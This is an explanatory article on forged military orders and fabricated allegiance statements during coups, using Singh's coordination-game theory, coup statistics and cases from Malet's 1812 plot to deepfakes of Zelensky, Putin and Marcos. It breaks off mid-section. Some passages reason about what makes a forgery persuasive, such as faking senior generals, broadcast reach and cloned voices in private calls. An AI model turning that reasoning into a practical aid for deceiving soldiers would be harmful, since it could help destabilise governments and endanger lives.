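# Fabricated orders and statements aimed at soldiers' loyalty during coups and disputed successions

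## Why coups turn on what officers expect other officers to do

Fabricated orders and statements are false messages that one side in a struggle for power uses to try to win the obedience of soldiers and police. Some are forged orders to a unit in the name of someone with the right to command it. Some are fabricated allegiance statements, in which a general or an ordinary soldier appears to take a side or break with one. Others announce that the president has fled or the government has fallen. In October 1812 a French general, Claude-François de Malet, brought troops out of their Paris barracks with forged papers announcing Napoleon's death. By 2026 a forger can use artificial intelligence to make a video in which a serving general appears to speak in his own voice.

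Fabricated orders and statements have most of their effect during a contested transfer of power, when rival people or groups claim the right to govern and to command the armed forces. A coup, a disputed election or the sudden death of a ruler can lead to such a contest. Courts and parliaments may have firm views about who should govern, but during the dispute the outcome often depends on whom soldiers and police obey. Each officer has to choose without knowing what the others will choose, and a forger tries to influence what officers expect each other to do.

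### What counts as a coup, and how often coups succeed

A coup attempt is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove those in power. This definition is lightly reworded from Powell and Thyne (2011), two political scientists who merged fourteen earlier lists of coups for *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. It excludes a Thai general's advice to his prime minister to step down in 2008, because the general broke no law. It also excludes the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979, because that army was foreign. Nepalese police who revolted over poor rations never challenged the prime minister, so their revolt was a mutiny. An attempt can qualify without any deaths, and most coups kill few people.

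By this definition, Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. The men who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held power for three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. More than two thirds of the attempts took place in Africa and the Americas. A later tally from the same data, in *Coups and Regimes*, reached 491 attempts, about half of them successful. The success rate was higher from 2003 to 2010, when twelve of eighteen attempts succeeded.

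In a self-coup, a leader who took office legally tries to stay in power or gain powers illegally. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their list of candidate coups because the person seizing power was already the chief executive. By one estimate, there were 148 self-coup attempts between 1946 and the start of 2021, more than a quarter of them in democracies. Soldiers face much the same choice in a self-coup as in a coup, but the choice is harder because the person giving the illegal order may still be their lawful commander.

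Powell and Thyne also left out plots and rumours, because journalists often miss them and governments have a motive to invent them to justify arrests. The roughly even odds therefore apply only to attempts in which somebody visibly moved to take power. A hoax video announcing a coup, with no troops on the streets, would not be counted, so these figures don't show how often false reports of coups have come to nothing.

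### Joining the side that looks like winning

The strategist Edward Luttwak, who wrote the best-known handbook on coups, explained their success or failure mainly by secrecy, speed and tactical skill, as one might explain the outcome of a battle. Other writers compare a coup to an election among officers, won by the side that more of them prefer. The political scientist Naunihal Singh rejected both comparisons in *Seizing Power* (2014). According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Singh argues that the battle comparison fails because both sides belong to the same country and want to rule it, so neither wants to wreck it in a civil war, and the side that starts losing usually surrenders or runs. He rejects the election comparison because officers who had lived through coups told him that their own politics had little to do with which side they took.

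Singh instead treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", a line from the book quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. In the textbook example, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments, and each would rather sit through the other's choice than go alone. Officers in a coup may also have strong preferences, but for most of them the worst result is to end up shooting at colleagues on behalf of the losing side, so they look for the side that the others are about to join. Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that this also explains why coups are so seldom bloody, because Singh's interviewees did not want to sacrifice their soldiers' lives for a lost cause.

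Plotters who understand this say that they have already won instead of asking for help. "You don't say 'We can win if only we have your support,'" Singh told The New York Times in a remark that the Kellogg Institute reproduces. If enough officers believe the claim, they stop resisting and it comes true. That is why plotters so often head for the radio station, and why Singh holds that what they broadcast matters as much as controlling the transmitter. Giving reasons and grievances wastes airtime, because a hesitating colonel needs to hear that the other colonels have stopped hesitating.

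Officers also judge a speaker's support by who appears alongside him. At dawn on 30 April 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the armed forces to abandon President Nicolás Maduro, in a video that showed soldiers and armoured vehicles behind him. Singh told GZERO Media, in *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*, that the soldiers were too junior to help. An officer watching could not tell from them who supported Guaidó, whereas a row of generals would have had a very different effect. Singh also thought the government's response was weak, because Maduro waited twelve hours to appear on television. Singh's criticism of the video suggests that a forger would want to fake the presence of a senior officer, which would imply that many others had already changed sides.

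### What the evidence for this account looks like

Singh's evidence comes from hundreds of hours of interviews about seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, a study of the failed Soviet coup of 1991, and a data set of 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. The interviews support the theory most directly because they concern what officers thought at the time. They are also somewhat unreliable, because an officer explaining an old decision to a scholar has good reason to say he was protecting his men rather than admit he wanted the president gone.

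The failure of the Soviet coup is hard to explain by military strength alone. The plotters included the most powerful security officials in the country and had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who defied them. But according to Singh, as Orbach summarises him, Yeltsin's side spread misinformation that the junta was decrepit and that soldiers were deserting it in great numbers. The junta grew unsure whether its own troops would obey, cancelled the assault on the parliament building and soon fell apart. If Singh is right, false reports about other people's loyalty helped to save a government, so they can benefit a coup's opponents as well as its plotters.

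The main statistical test of this idea compares coup attempts by the rank of their leaders. Singh sorted attempts into those led from the top of the armed forces, usually by generals, those led from the middle by majors and colonels who command the fighting units, and those led from the bottom by captains, junior officers and enlisted men. He found that the chance of success rises with rank, whereas colonels ought to do well if coups were battles, because they have the troops. Singh attributed the generals' advantage to "soft power", because they can call meetings, telephone other commanders and speak in the name of the institution, so they can more easily make the result look settled.

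Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, used newer data covering 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts (roughly 146 of 191) and combat officers in 29% (roughly 83 of 286). They count officers as elite if they already belong to the political leadership, for example as a chief of staff or a member of a ruling junta, so the categories don't match rank exactly. They therefore class Gamal Abdel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt as a combat officers' coup, although a general took part, and his 1954 move against that general as an elite one, although he was still a colonel. They also counted a coup as successful only if the plotters held power for ten days, three more than Powell and Thyne required.

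The wide gap fits Singh's theory, but it could have other causes. Elite officers have access to the president's office as well as to communications. They may also be choosier about when to act. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, points out that plotters move as soon as the odds justify the risk of execution. On this model, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept, which is why it stays near one half even as attempts become rarer. A captain with little to lose might therefore act at a 29% chance of success while a chief of staff waits for 76%, even if both are equally skilled at shaping expectations.

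### One commander's arithmetic

A worked example shows how a piece of news affects an officer in this position, and how fakes change that effect. Suppose that rebels have moved against the government and a commander outside the capital must decide whether to join them. The numbers are invented, but their order is plausible, with backing a failed coup by far the worst result.

| | Rebels win | Rebels lose |
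|---|---|---|
| Commander joins the rebels | +1 | −4 |
| Commander stays loyal | −1 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the rebels win, joining is worth p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, on average, and staying loyal is worth −p. Joining is better when 5p − 4 is greater than −p, or when p is greater than 2/3. A commander who thinks the odds are even therefore stays loyal, so doubt about the outcome helps the sitting government.

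Suppose the commander initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the rebels are winning. Then a video appears in which the chief of the army declares for them. Such a video appears with probability 0.9 if the rebels are winning and 0.1 if they are not. In a hundred such situations, the rebels would be winning in 30, and the video would appear in 27 of those. They would be losing in the other 70, and the video would appear in 7 of those. Since 27 of the 34 videos would appear when the rebels are winning, a commander who sees one should put the chance that they are winning at 27/34, or about 79%. This is above the 2/3 threshold, so the commander joins.

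If forgery becomes easy, a losing side can also produce the video, and the 0.1 rises to 0.3. The video still appears in 27 of the thirty situations in which the rebels are winning, but it now appears in 21 of the other seventy. The chance that they are winning, given the video, falls to 27/48, or 56%, and the commander stays loyal. This happens even when the video is genuine and the chief of the army really has changed sides. The break-even point is about 0.19. If losing rebels can produce such a video more often than that, no video on its own will persuade this commander. This effect is closely related to the liar's dividend, the advantage someone gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake because people know that fakes exist.

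All of this assumes that the commander knows how common fakes have become. A commander who still uses the old estimate of 0.1 will see the video, calculate a 79% chance and join, when the true chance is 56%. At 56%, joining is worth about −1.2 and staying loyal about −0.6. The same rise in forgery therefore leads officers who are unaware of it to join losing rebellions, and makes those who are aware of it ignore real defections. Which effect is larger depends on what officers believe about fakes, and those beliefs may lag behind the technology or run ahead of it.

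If no video appears, the chance that the rebels are winning drops from 30% to under 5% before forgery spreads, and to about 6% afterward. Rebels who are winning must therefore still publish a video, even if their audience only half believes it.

The example badly oversimplifies by treating p as a fact about the world that the commander tries to estimate. In a real coup, p depends on what the commanders do. If all of them join, the rebels win, and if none do, the rebels lose. Both outcomes are stable because no commander regrets the choice in either case, and the same officers, with the same opinions and weapons, could end up in either one. If a video, even a forged one, raises enough commanders' estimates of p above 2/3, they join and its claim becomes true.

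### Grievances, oaths and legitimacy

Many scholars think this gives too little weight to what officers want. Orbach, a historian of the German and Japanese militaries, objects that Singh's sample starts in 1950 and that seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana, so the findings may reflect African armies of the period more than coups in general. He offers two older cases in which belief seems to have decided the outcome.

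On 20 July 1944 German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler and seize the state. For a few hours their assurances that the whole army was with them had some effect on undecided officers. Then the regime announced by radio that Hitler had survived, and even supporters began to abandon the plot. Everyone involved had assumed that soldiers steeped in Nazi ideology would not follow their generals against a living Hitler. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers assassinated political and military leaders and occupied the centre of the city. Some undecided officers were leaning towards them until Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the revolt down. Because Japan held its emperor to be divine, his order settled which side the army would take, although the generals took another three days to end the revolt, which they did without a battle.

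Rabinowitz makes the same point with one of Singh's own cases. The plotters who moved against Ghana's ruling council in 1967 controlled the message and created enough confusion to keep senior officers passive, but they failed because mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. She suspects that a convincing message may depend on something more basic, such as whether soldiers regard the government as legitimate. The legal scholar Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argues similarly that one has to understand a society before applying game theory to it. A country where bloodless coups are routine differs from Chile in 1973, where the army's seizure of power broke with a long democratic tradition.

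Much of this can be restated in Singh's terms. The German conspirators needed Hitler dead because of what they expected ordinary soldiers to do, and Hirohito's order worked partly because each officer knew that every other officer would obey it. Ideology in these cases was a shared expectation about how other people would behave. But this does not answer the whole objection, as the worked example shows. Suppose the commander gains 3 extra points if the hated government falls. They get those points whether or not they join, since one commander seldom settles the outcome, so the threshold stays at 2/3. Political preference of that sort does not affect the decision, as Singh's interviewees said. But suppose the commander loses 2 points for breaking an oath, whether or not the coup succeeds. Joining is then the better choice only if p is greater than 1, which is impossible, so no video will persuade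 them. A true believer who gains 2 points from taking part will join whenever p is greater than 1/3.

In this model, officers' feelings about the act itself matter far more than their feelings about the outcome. That seems fair, since convictions determine how many officers are open to persuasion, and expectations about other officers then sway those who are. A forger has few people to persuade in an army where most officers treat their oath as binding. The Ghanaian officers who made the arrests in 1967 seem to have treated theirs that way.

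Physical control of the leader also matters. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, used data on coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters who captured the leader were significantly more likely to succeed. Turkey in July 2016 fits the pattern. The rebels took a national television station and broadcast their claim, much as Singh would have advised, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan remained free and reached the nation through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the opposition parties denounced the coup. A free president who speaks live can also rebut any announcement that he has fallen, so seizing the leader is partly a way to control what officers believe.

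### Why a broadcast differs from a thousand private messages

Singh took from the political scientist Michael Chwe the idea that public events create common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. These further levels matter when people are willing to act only together. For example, two commanders might each be willing to join a revolt only if the other does. If one sends the plan by a courier who might not get through, the sender won't know whether it arrived. The recipient can send back a confirmation, but then won't know whether that arrived. No finite number of couriers can remove all doubt, but a single sentence spoken with both commanders in the same room can.

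Coup plotters must convince each officer that they will win and that everyone else thinks so too. Singh told the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 2019, in an exchange that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), that this requires officers to know they have all heard the same thing at the same moment. A national broadcast comes closest to achieving this. When Guaidó announced his uprising on Twitter, a unit commander who saw the post could not tell how many other commanders had seen it. The commander had reason to guess very few, because military intelligence would have regarded any officer who followed Guaidó's account as a traitor. Coups happen in hours, and Singh told GZERO Media that a viral tweet reaches perhaps 2% of a population over five days.

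Under the earlier payoffs, a commander joins a revolt only if its chance of success is at least 2/3, so a video that reaches only some commanders can fail even if most who see it find it convincing. Suppose the rebels need eight of the country's ten commanders, and every commander who sees the video would join if confident enough that enough others will. A commander who has seen it needs at least seven of the other nine to have seen it too. If each of them had an independent one in two chance of seeing it, the probability of seven or more is 9%. At three in four it is 60%, still short of 2/3, so everyone who saw the video and made this calculation stays loyal. At nine in ten it is 95%, and the revolt can go ahead. If a broadcast reaches everyone, and everyone knows that it has, commanders no longer have to estimate how many others saw it.

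Because officers act on what they expect other officers to do, a fabricated allegiance statement has limited effect while it only passes from phone to phone. Everyone who sees it may believe it, yet nobody may act on it until a television channel or an official account repeats it and people know that others have seen it too. A forged order does not depend on this shared knowledge. It goes to one unit and relies on the habit of obedience, so the soldiers who receive it may never ask what other units are doing.

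Broadcasts may no longer work the way Singh described. Orbach thinks the emphasis on a single seized station is dated, because in a country with many channels and social media neither side can silence the other. On this view, both sides now campaign in public at the same time, each announcing that the matter is settled and trying to make the other's news look fake.

### Synthetic media and cheapfakes

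Synthetic media are audio, video or images generated or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated sexual content made with face-swapping software. Its meaning has stayed loose. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, reviewed 826 academic papers and found no clear definition in 167 of them. In the rest, 95% of the definitions involved transferring one identity onto another, and almost as many assumed an intention to deceive.

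Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, describe the main techniques. Voice cloning produces speech that sounds like a particular person, either from typed text or by converting another speaker's words, and Gazis and colleagues name false command messages as one military use. Lip-syncing alters mainly the mouth region of existing footage so that the lips match a new soundtrack. Faking a general's speech this way requires little fabrication, because the uniform, flags, office and face in the picture can all be real. Face swapping places one person's face on another's body, and face reenactment makes a target's face copy a performer's expressions. The newest systems generate a whole scene from a written description, so they can fabricate events as well as speeches, such as a column of tanks arriving at a ministry.

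Deepfakes are made from recordings of the target. Gazis and colleagues distinguish models trained on one person from general models that can imitate many people. A person-specific model needs footage with varied poses, expressions and lighting, and it tends to fail on angles missing from that footage. A general model needs much less material from the target because it has already been trained on other people's faces and voices. Liu and colleagues note that face swapping from a single example was already possible in 2021. By 2026, a lack of recordings is seldom an obstacle to imitating prominent people, since interviews, livestreams and military briefings provide plenty. Fewer recordings exist of an obscure battalion commander, but a forger trying to move undecided officers has little use for one and would rather imitate the chiefs of staff, whose word would carry weight and who appear on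 television.

Cheapfakes are deceptive media made without AI, such as a false caption, a selective edit or an impersonation. A video of a general's speech from an earlier crisis, posted as if it were from this morning, can give a colonel the same false belief as the best deepfake. But a cheapfake requires a clip that fits or an actor who sounds right, while synthetic media lets the forger write any message in the chosen officer's voice and change it an hour later. Journalists can find and date the original of recaptioned footage, and often of lip-synced video too, because it alters existing footage of the general. A cloned voice in a phone call leaves no such original, and unless the officer who answers records the call, there may be nothing to examine afterwards.

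## Forged orders

A forged order has three parts: a claimed sender, a claim that this sender has the right to command the recipient, and an instruction. One part can be false while the others are true. A general dismissed last week may put his genuine signature on an order he no longer has the right to give. Recipients can ask the supposed sender whether the message is real, or ask whether the sender still holds the office. They can also compare the instruction with what else they know about that day, which is how a staff officer in Paris stopped General Malet.

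### Paris, October 1812

Malet's plan relied on Napoleon being far away in Russia. Ordinary reports from Paris took about a month to reach him, according to Dague's *Henri Clarke, Minister of War, and the Malet Conspiracy* (1996). Even the special courier who later took him news of the coup needed about two weeks. If someone in Paris announced his death, he could not contradict it until long after the matter was settled.

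At half past two on the morning of 23 October, a few hours after escaping from confinement, Malet set out in heavy rain for the Popincourt barracks, wearing the embroidered uniform and plumed hat of a general of brigade. LeMay's *The Conspiracy of General Malet, 1812* describes Malet's two companions as a corporal dressed as a captain and a failed poet wearing a tricolour sash to look like a police commissioner.

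At about four o'clock Malet went to Colonel Gabriel Soulier, who commanded the 10th Cohort of the National Guard, a unit of men with flat feet and other disabilities. He told Soulier that Napoleon had died in Russia and handed him forged papers in which the Senate had set up a new government. Soulier's men were to help arrest the minister of police, the minister of war, the archchancellor and the commander of the Paris garrison. The papers also promoted Soulier to general. Soulier, who was ill and shocked by the news, authorised the cohort to assemble.

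The soldiers followed Malet to La Force prison, where the guards released two generals, Lahorie and Guidal, on his orders. The police minister, Savary, later reported that Malet had fooled the generals too. Guidal was supposed to arrest the minister of war and the archchancellor, but he had a grudge against Savary and went with Lahorie to arrest him instead, so the other two stayed free. By half past eight Savary and the head of the Paris police were in cells, and Lahorie had taken over the police ministry.

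The garrison commander, General Hulin, asked to see the Senate's orders and the warrant for his arrest. Malet shot him in the face and took the division's seal. He then crossed the street to headquarters, where Colonel Jean Doucet had already received a letter promoting him to general and telling him to occupy key buildings. Doucet did not believe it. The forged papers put Napoleon's death on 7 October, but Doucet knew Napoleon had written to Paris after that date. He also knew the Senate had not met the night before, and he recognised Malet as an old conspirator who had been in an asylum. He seized and gagged Malet and sent the cohort back to its barracks, and by nine o'clock the coup was over.

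In Dague's account, none of Doucet's reasons for doubting the papers concerned the quality of the forgery. The papers convinced Soulier, who knew nothing that contradicted them, but Doucet worked where Napoleon's letters arrived. Even if the emperor had died, his infant son was the lawful heir, so any officer could have asked why a new government was arresting ministers. Napoleon was angry that nobody had thought of the boy.

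By the end of October, firing squads had shot Malet and three officers he had duped, Lahorie, Guidal and Soulier. One member of the tribunal protested that the cohort's men had been tricked and were not disloyal. The minister of war sent the cohort to Bremen and suspended generals whose conduct that morning he thought suspect. Napoleon at first could not believe that one man had so easily deceived senior officers and whole units.

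### Skhirat, July 1971

The officers who sent troops against King Hassan II of Morocco in 1971 needed less forgery. Lieutenant-Colonel M'hamed Ababou ran an army school for non-commissioned officers at Ahermoumou, and on 10 July he led as many as 1,400 of its cadets to the seaside palace at Skhirat, where the king was holding a birthday party for several hundred guests. The cadets attacked with grenades and automatic weapons and killed about a hundred guests while the king hid in a bathroom. Ababou's main ally, General Mohamed Medbouh, headed the king's military household.

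The cadets' real commander gave these orders, so they were not forged in the strict sense, but the reason the officers gave may have been false. Africa Confidential's *The royal escape* (1971) set out the official version two weeks later. In that version, the cadets left the school that morning for an exercise with live ammunition near Casablanca. Their officers waited until they reached the palace to tell them that a coup was under way inside and that they had to save the king. If that is true, Ababou used the king's authority to draw the cadets into an attack on the king.

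Some of the evidence for this version comes from people with no reason to help the palace. Ahmed Marzouki, an instructor at the school who took part, later spent eighteen years in one of the king's secret prisons. According to Le Cube's biography, *Ahmed Marzouki*, the men also thought they were going away for training, though it doesn't mention what they heard at the gate. The American ambassador, Stuart Rockwell, was lying face down outside the palace when the cadets found the king. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that collects diplomats' memories, he recalled that they promptly declared their loyalty and laid down their arms. He said that officers had "apparently" told the cadets that the king was in danger, so he was probably repeating what he heard afterwards.

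Military Wiki's *1971 Moroccan coup d'état attempt* adds that the cadet who came face to face with the king apologised for not recognising him, and that a military court acquitted 1,008 cadets the following year. The acquittals are consistent with the claim that officers had deceived the cadets. But the court was the king's, and the monarchy was damaged less by the story that cadets had been tricked than by the story that its army hated it.

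Africa Confidential's correspondent thought the official version "lacks credibility, to say the least". One soldier told the guests that the attackers were acting "in the name of the army and the people". Others called out Moroccans by name and shot them as they stepped forward. As the convoy left for the capital, cadets waved their weapons and shouted "Vive la Révolution!"

Both sets of evidence can be right, because the 1,400 men may have believed different things. Most of them probably left the school expecting an exercise, and many then heard that the king was in danger. A smaller group must have known more, including whoever decided which guests to call out. If the deception happened as the government described, it needed to last only from the gate to the first shots, because by then the cadets were part of the attack. The cadets who went on to Rabat and seized the radio station can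 hardly have believed they were still rescuing the king, since the rebels used the station to announce that he was dead and the country was a republic.

Nobody seems to have questioned the orders until the king came out of hiding, more than two hours after the attack began. Loyal troops retook Rabat that day, Ababou died in the fighting, and three days later the government shot ten senior officers without trial. According to Jadaliyya's *The Moroccan Non-Exception*, the state secretly imprisoned 58 soldiers after this coup attempt and another in 1972, and 32 of them died. Marzouki, whose original sentence was five years, survived.

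### The fake surrender of March 2022

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers posted a roughly one-minute video on the website of the television station Ukraine 24. In it, a fake President Volodymyr Zelensky told his soldiers to lay down their arms. The hackers also ran the message on the station's live news ticker, with the false claim that Zelensky had fled Kyiv, as Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022) reported.

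The deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video appeared on 16 March 2022, fourteen days after Ukraine's Land Forces published a warning about such a video. Hendrix (2022), in *Purported Deepfake of Ukrainian President Zelensky Aired on Television Station Website*, wrote on 16 March that hackers had distributed it "today". Holroyd and Olorunselu (2022), in *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war*, reproduce the warning, a Facebook post dated 2 March, and place the video two weeks later. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, mistakenly date the video to 2 March.

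Several Ukrainian agencies warned of a fake surrender video at the same time, before one had appeared, a practice known as pre-bunking. The Land Forces asked people to imagine seeing Zelensky announce a surrender on television, and IMI's *Russia will use deep-fake about Ukraine's capitulation* (2022) carried a nearly identical text from the government's Center for Countering Disinformation the next morning. Military intelligence said such a video would be meant to sow panic and convince troops to surrender. It added that Ukrainians had "stocked up on popcorn" and were looking forward to it (Balachuk, *Intelligence*, 2022).

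The deepfake of Zelensky was poor. Viewers noticed that the accent was wrong, and *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams 'childish' viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022) described his head as planted crudely on a pale, motionless body. One copy reached more than 120,000 views on Twitter before the large platforms took the video down. Zelensky posted his own video the same day, saying that only Russian soldiers should give up their arms.

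The only claim that any soldier obeyed comes from the Russian side. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* reports that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels called the video a fake but boasted that it had made some Ukrainian troops surrender. The channels had an obvious motive to say so, and DFRLab gives no evidence that it was true.

Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness credited the warning and the quick rebuttal, but also said that the video was not well made. The fake Zelensky asked soldiers to surrender to an invader, which few of them wanted to do. According to DFRLab, he also said that he had resigned, and a president who has resigned has no right to give orders. Any of these might have been enough to defeat the video, and one case can't show which mattered. On the same day, a fake Putin announced Russia's surrender and told his troops to "go home while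 you're alive". That video had no visible effect either, although Russia had apparently run no campaign of advance warnings, so such warnings may have mattered less than they seemed to in the Zelensky case.

### Broadcast orders in Russia and the Philippines

On 5 June 2023, radio stations in Russian regions bordering Ukraine broadcast an emergency address in a voice like Putin's. The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023) described it as probably artificially generated. The voice said that Ukrainian troops, armed by NATO, had invaded three border regions. It announced martial law there and a general mobilisation. IPI's *Fake Putin speech broadcasted by radio in regions near Ukraine* quotes it telling residents to "evacuate deeper into Russia". Semafor reported that the address was also shown on television.

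This forgery had a better delivery route than the Zelensky video because it aired on real stations. DW noted that the authorities had moved some people out of the border area in the preceding days, which also made the setting plausible. The radio station Mir told reporters that the intrusion lasted about 40 minutes, according to NDTV. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the hack, and regional governments told residents to stay calm. Officials in the Rostov region, however, told the state news agency TASS that nobody had hacked the regional station. Peskov spoke only of "some regions" and of Mir, so both statements may be true, or the Rostov officials may have wanted to prevent alarm.

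The evacuation instruction was meant for civilians, and there is no public sign that any military unit moved because of the broadcast. A unit commander who heard it would also have expected mobilisation orders from his own headquarters.

In April 2024 a YouTube channel with thousands of subscribers posted audio imitating the voice of Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr over a slideshow of Chinese ships. The fake Marcos said he could no longer allow China's actions to harm Filipinos, and appeared to direct the armed forces to respond. The president's communications office responded that "no such directive exists", according to the South China Morning Post's *'Audio deepfake' of Marcos Jnr ordering military action against China*. The office could deny the order without proving anything about the audio because it knew what the president had ordered.

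Filipino soldiers were unlikely to obey the clip, because armies do not receive orders through YouTube slideshows. The greater danger was that a Chinese officer might believe the audio and mistake an ordinary movement of ships for its result. About 11,000 American and 5,000 Filipino troops had begun a joint exercise the day before the denial. An official in the communications office called the clip serious because it touched on foreign policy, whereas earlier fakes had shown Marcos singing and dancing.

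### Forgeries sent to a few people

The AI cases so far were public, but a forger can also approach a few people directly, as Malet did with his letters. DFRLab describes a Zoom call that hackers held with members of Ukraine's International Legion, a unit of foreign volunteers, using doctored footage of former president Petro Poroshenko. They got the soldiers to agree with inflammatory remarks about Zelensky, and the recording then leaked. The picture had flaws, but the callers could blame a poor connection. The Kyiv Independent, a newspaper, concluded that Russian disinformation actors were responsible.

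In June 2025 someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted at least five people over the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails in a cloned voice. The Washington Post reported in July that a State Department cable had warned diplomats about the campaign, which officials described as unsophisticated and unsuccessful.

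The Poroshenko callers wanted embarrassing statements, and whoever impersonated Rubio was probably after information or access to accounts. Neither forgery included a military order, but both show why private forgeries are harder to rebut. Thousands of viewers pointed out flaws in the Zelensky video within hours, and Zelensky himself saw it. A private call has no such audience, and the person being impersonated may not learn about it for weeks.

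Private forgeries are harder to count than public ones. The Poroshenko call became known because the hackers wanted people to hear the recording, and the Rubio messages became known because recipients or their staff reported them. An officer who had moved troops because of a cloned voice would have good reason to keep quiet, and so would his superiors. It is therefore hard to estimate from the known cases how often private forgeries succeed.

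### Does AI make forged orders work?

Byman and colleagues list "falsifying orders" among the military uses of deepfakes, and mention fake videos of senior leaders telling soldiers to retreat or surrender. There is little evidence so far that such videos work. Troops moved in the two older cases, which did not involve AI, but no unit is confirmed to have obeyed any of the AI-made orders.

| Case | How the order arrived | When people could next see or hear the leader | Did troops act on it? |
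|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1812 | A man in a general's uniform, with papers | Nearly four weeks, by fast courier there and back | Yes, until Doucet intervened |
| Skhirat, 1971 | The cadets' own commander | Just over two hours | Yes, up to 1,400 cadets |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Hacked website and news ticker | Same day | No confirmed case |
| Russia, 2023 | Hacked radio and television | Kremlin denied it the same day | No known case |
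| Philippines, 2024 | YouTube | His office denied it while it was circulating | No known case |

Five cases are too few to settle the question, and the comparison is not quite fair. Whoever made the three public fakes may have wanted to cause panic or embarrassment without expecting troops to obey. The fakes also date from 2022 to 2024, and the tools for making them have improved greatly since.

Still, better tools would probably not have removed most of the obstacles forgers faced. In March 2022 Hetzner and Kahn thought that perhaps a few dozen people in the world could make a convincing deepfake. Less than a year later, Byman and colleagues estimated that anyone with a reasonable background in machine learning could produce deepfakes in quantity on hardware costing no more than $10,000. The Russian and Philippine fakes came after that change and imitated voices well enough to alarm two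 governments, but no troops are known to have moved.

Malet had several advantages over the fake Zelensky. He stood in front of Colonel Soulier in uniform and could answer a question or cut it short. He carried written orders, the usual kind in 1812. It was before dawn, so Soulier had nobody convenient to ask. The orders also called for tasks that a garrison unit might really perform, such as escorting a prisoner. The fake Zelensky told soldiers to surrender in a speech, but an army would expect such an order to come through its own commanders.

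Malet's presence and timing mattered because they made his orders harder to check. Suppose an officer thinks an order is genuine with probability *q*, obeying a forgery would do harm *F*, and a reliable check would do harm *c* through delay and the offence it gives to a superior. Obeying at once has an expected harm of (1 − *q*)*F*, so checking is worthwhile whenever *c* is smaller than that. If *F* is 100 and the officer is 90% sure of the order, a check is worthwhile when *c* is below 10. Soulier, with a general waiting at four in the morning, probably thought *c* was higher, and Hulin was nearly killed after asking for the papers. A Ukrainian soldier who saw the video in 2022 could check by looking at a phone. Even if that soldier was 99% sure the video was real, the expected harm of obeying was 1, and the delay from looking at a phone was less harmful than that.

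Publicity made the checks even easier. A large audience helps a fabricated statement of allegiance but mostly hurts a forged order, because it includes the supposed sender and everyone else who can expose the forgery. The makers of the Zelensky video may have hoped that soldiers would expect each other to surrender, but the video's failure was also public.

AI would not have saved Malet either. Even with a cloned voice of the Senate's president, the Senate would not have met, and Doucet would still have known about the letters. A later date for the emperor's death would have been a better choice, but Malet would have needed to know what was in the garrison's post to choose it.

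AI could help a forger most in private conversations with officers who take orders by voice and know how their superior sounds. Until recently that familiarity gave them some protection, but voice cloning removes it. Armed forces have older defences against impostors, such as code checks and call-backs, but in a contested transfer of power headquarters may have split, and an officer who calls back to verify an order may reach someone who has joined the other side.

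## Invented declarations by generals and soldiers

A forger who cannot pass for an officer's commander can still try to mislead that officer about which side everyone else is on. Fabricated statements of allegiance, such as a fake video of a general changing sides, do this without giving any orders. Forgers used them long before AI, for example in the radio broadcasts that accompanied the 1954 coup in Guatemala.

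Such statements are also harder to check than orders. A staff officer who doubts an order can ask the headquarters that should have issued it. But if a statement claims that the army chief has turned against the president, only the chief knows for certain whether it is true. The president's office will probably deny it either way, and a chief who really has defected may be under arrest by the time anyone calls. The best evidence is the chief speaking live and in person, though viewers may still suspect coercion.

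Most of the fakes that have appeared since 2023 are of three kinds. Some show a named commander turning on the government, and others show unidentified soldiers threatening revolt. In the third kind, a military chief stays at his post but voices a grievance that suggests the forces are splitting. A hesitating colonel would give most weight to a named commander, for the same reason that Singh thought Guaidó needed generals beside him. But a fake of a named commander is easier to disprove than one of invented soldiers, because the real commander can go on television an hour later and deny it.

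### General Zaluzhny turns on the president

Valery Zaluzhny commanded Ukraine's armed forces in November 2023, when the summer's counteroffensive had failed and the public was looking for someone to blame. On 6 November his aide, Major Gennady Chastyakov, died at home when an explosive device in a birthday present went off. The next evening Volodymyr Aryev, a member of parliament from former president Poroshenko's party, wrote on Facebook that the defence minister had asked Zelensky to dismiss Zaluzhny. According to the Kyiv Post, Aryev deleted the post after twenty minutes and called it a mistake.

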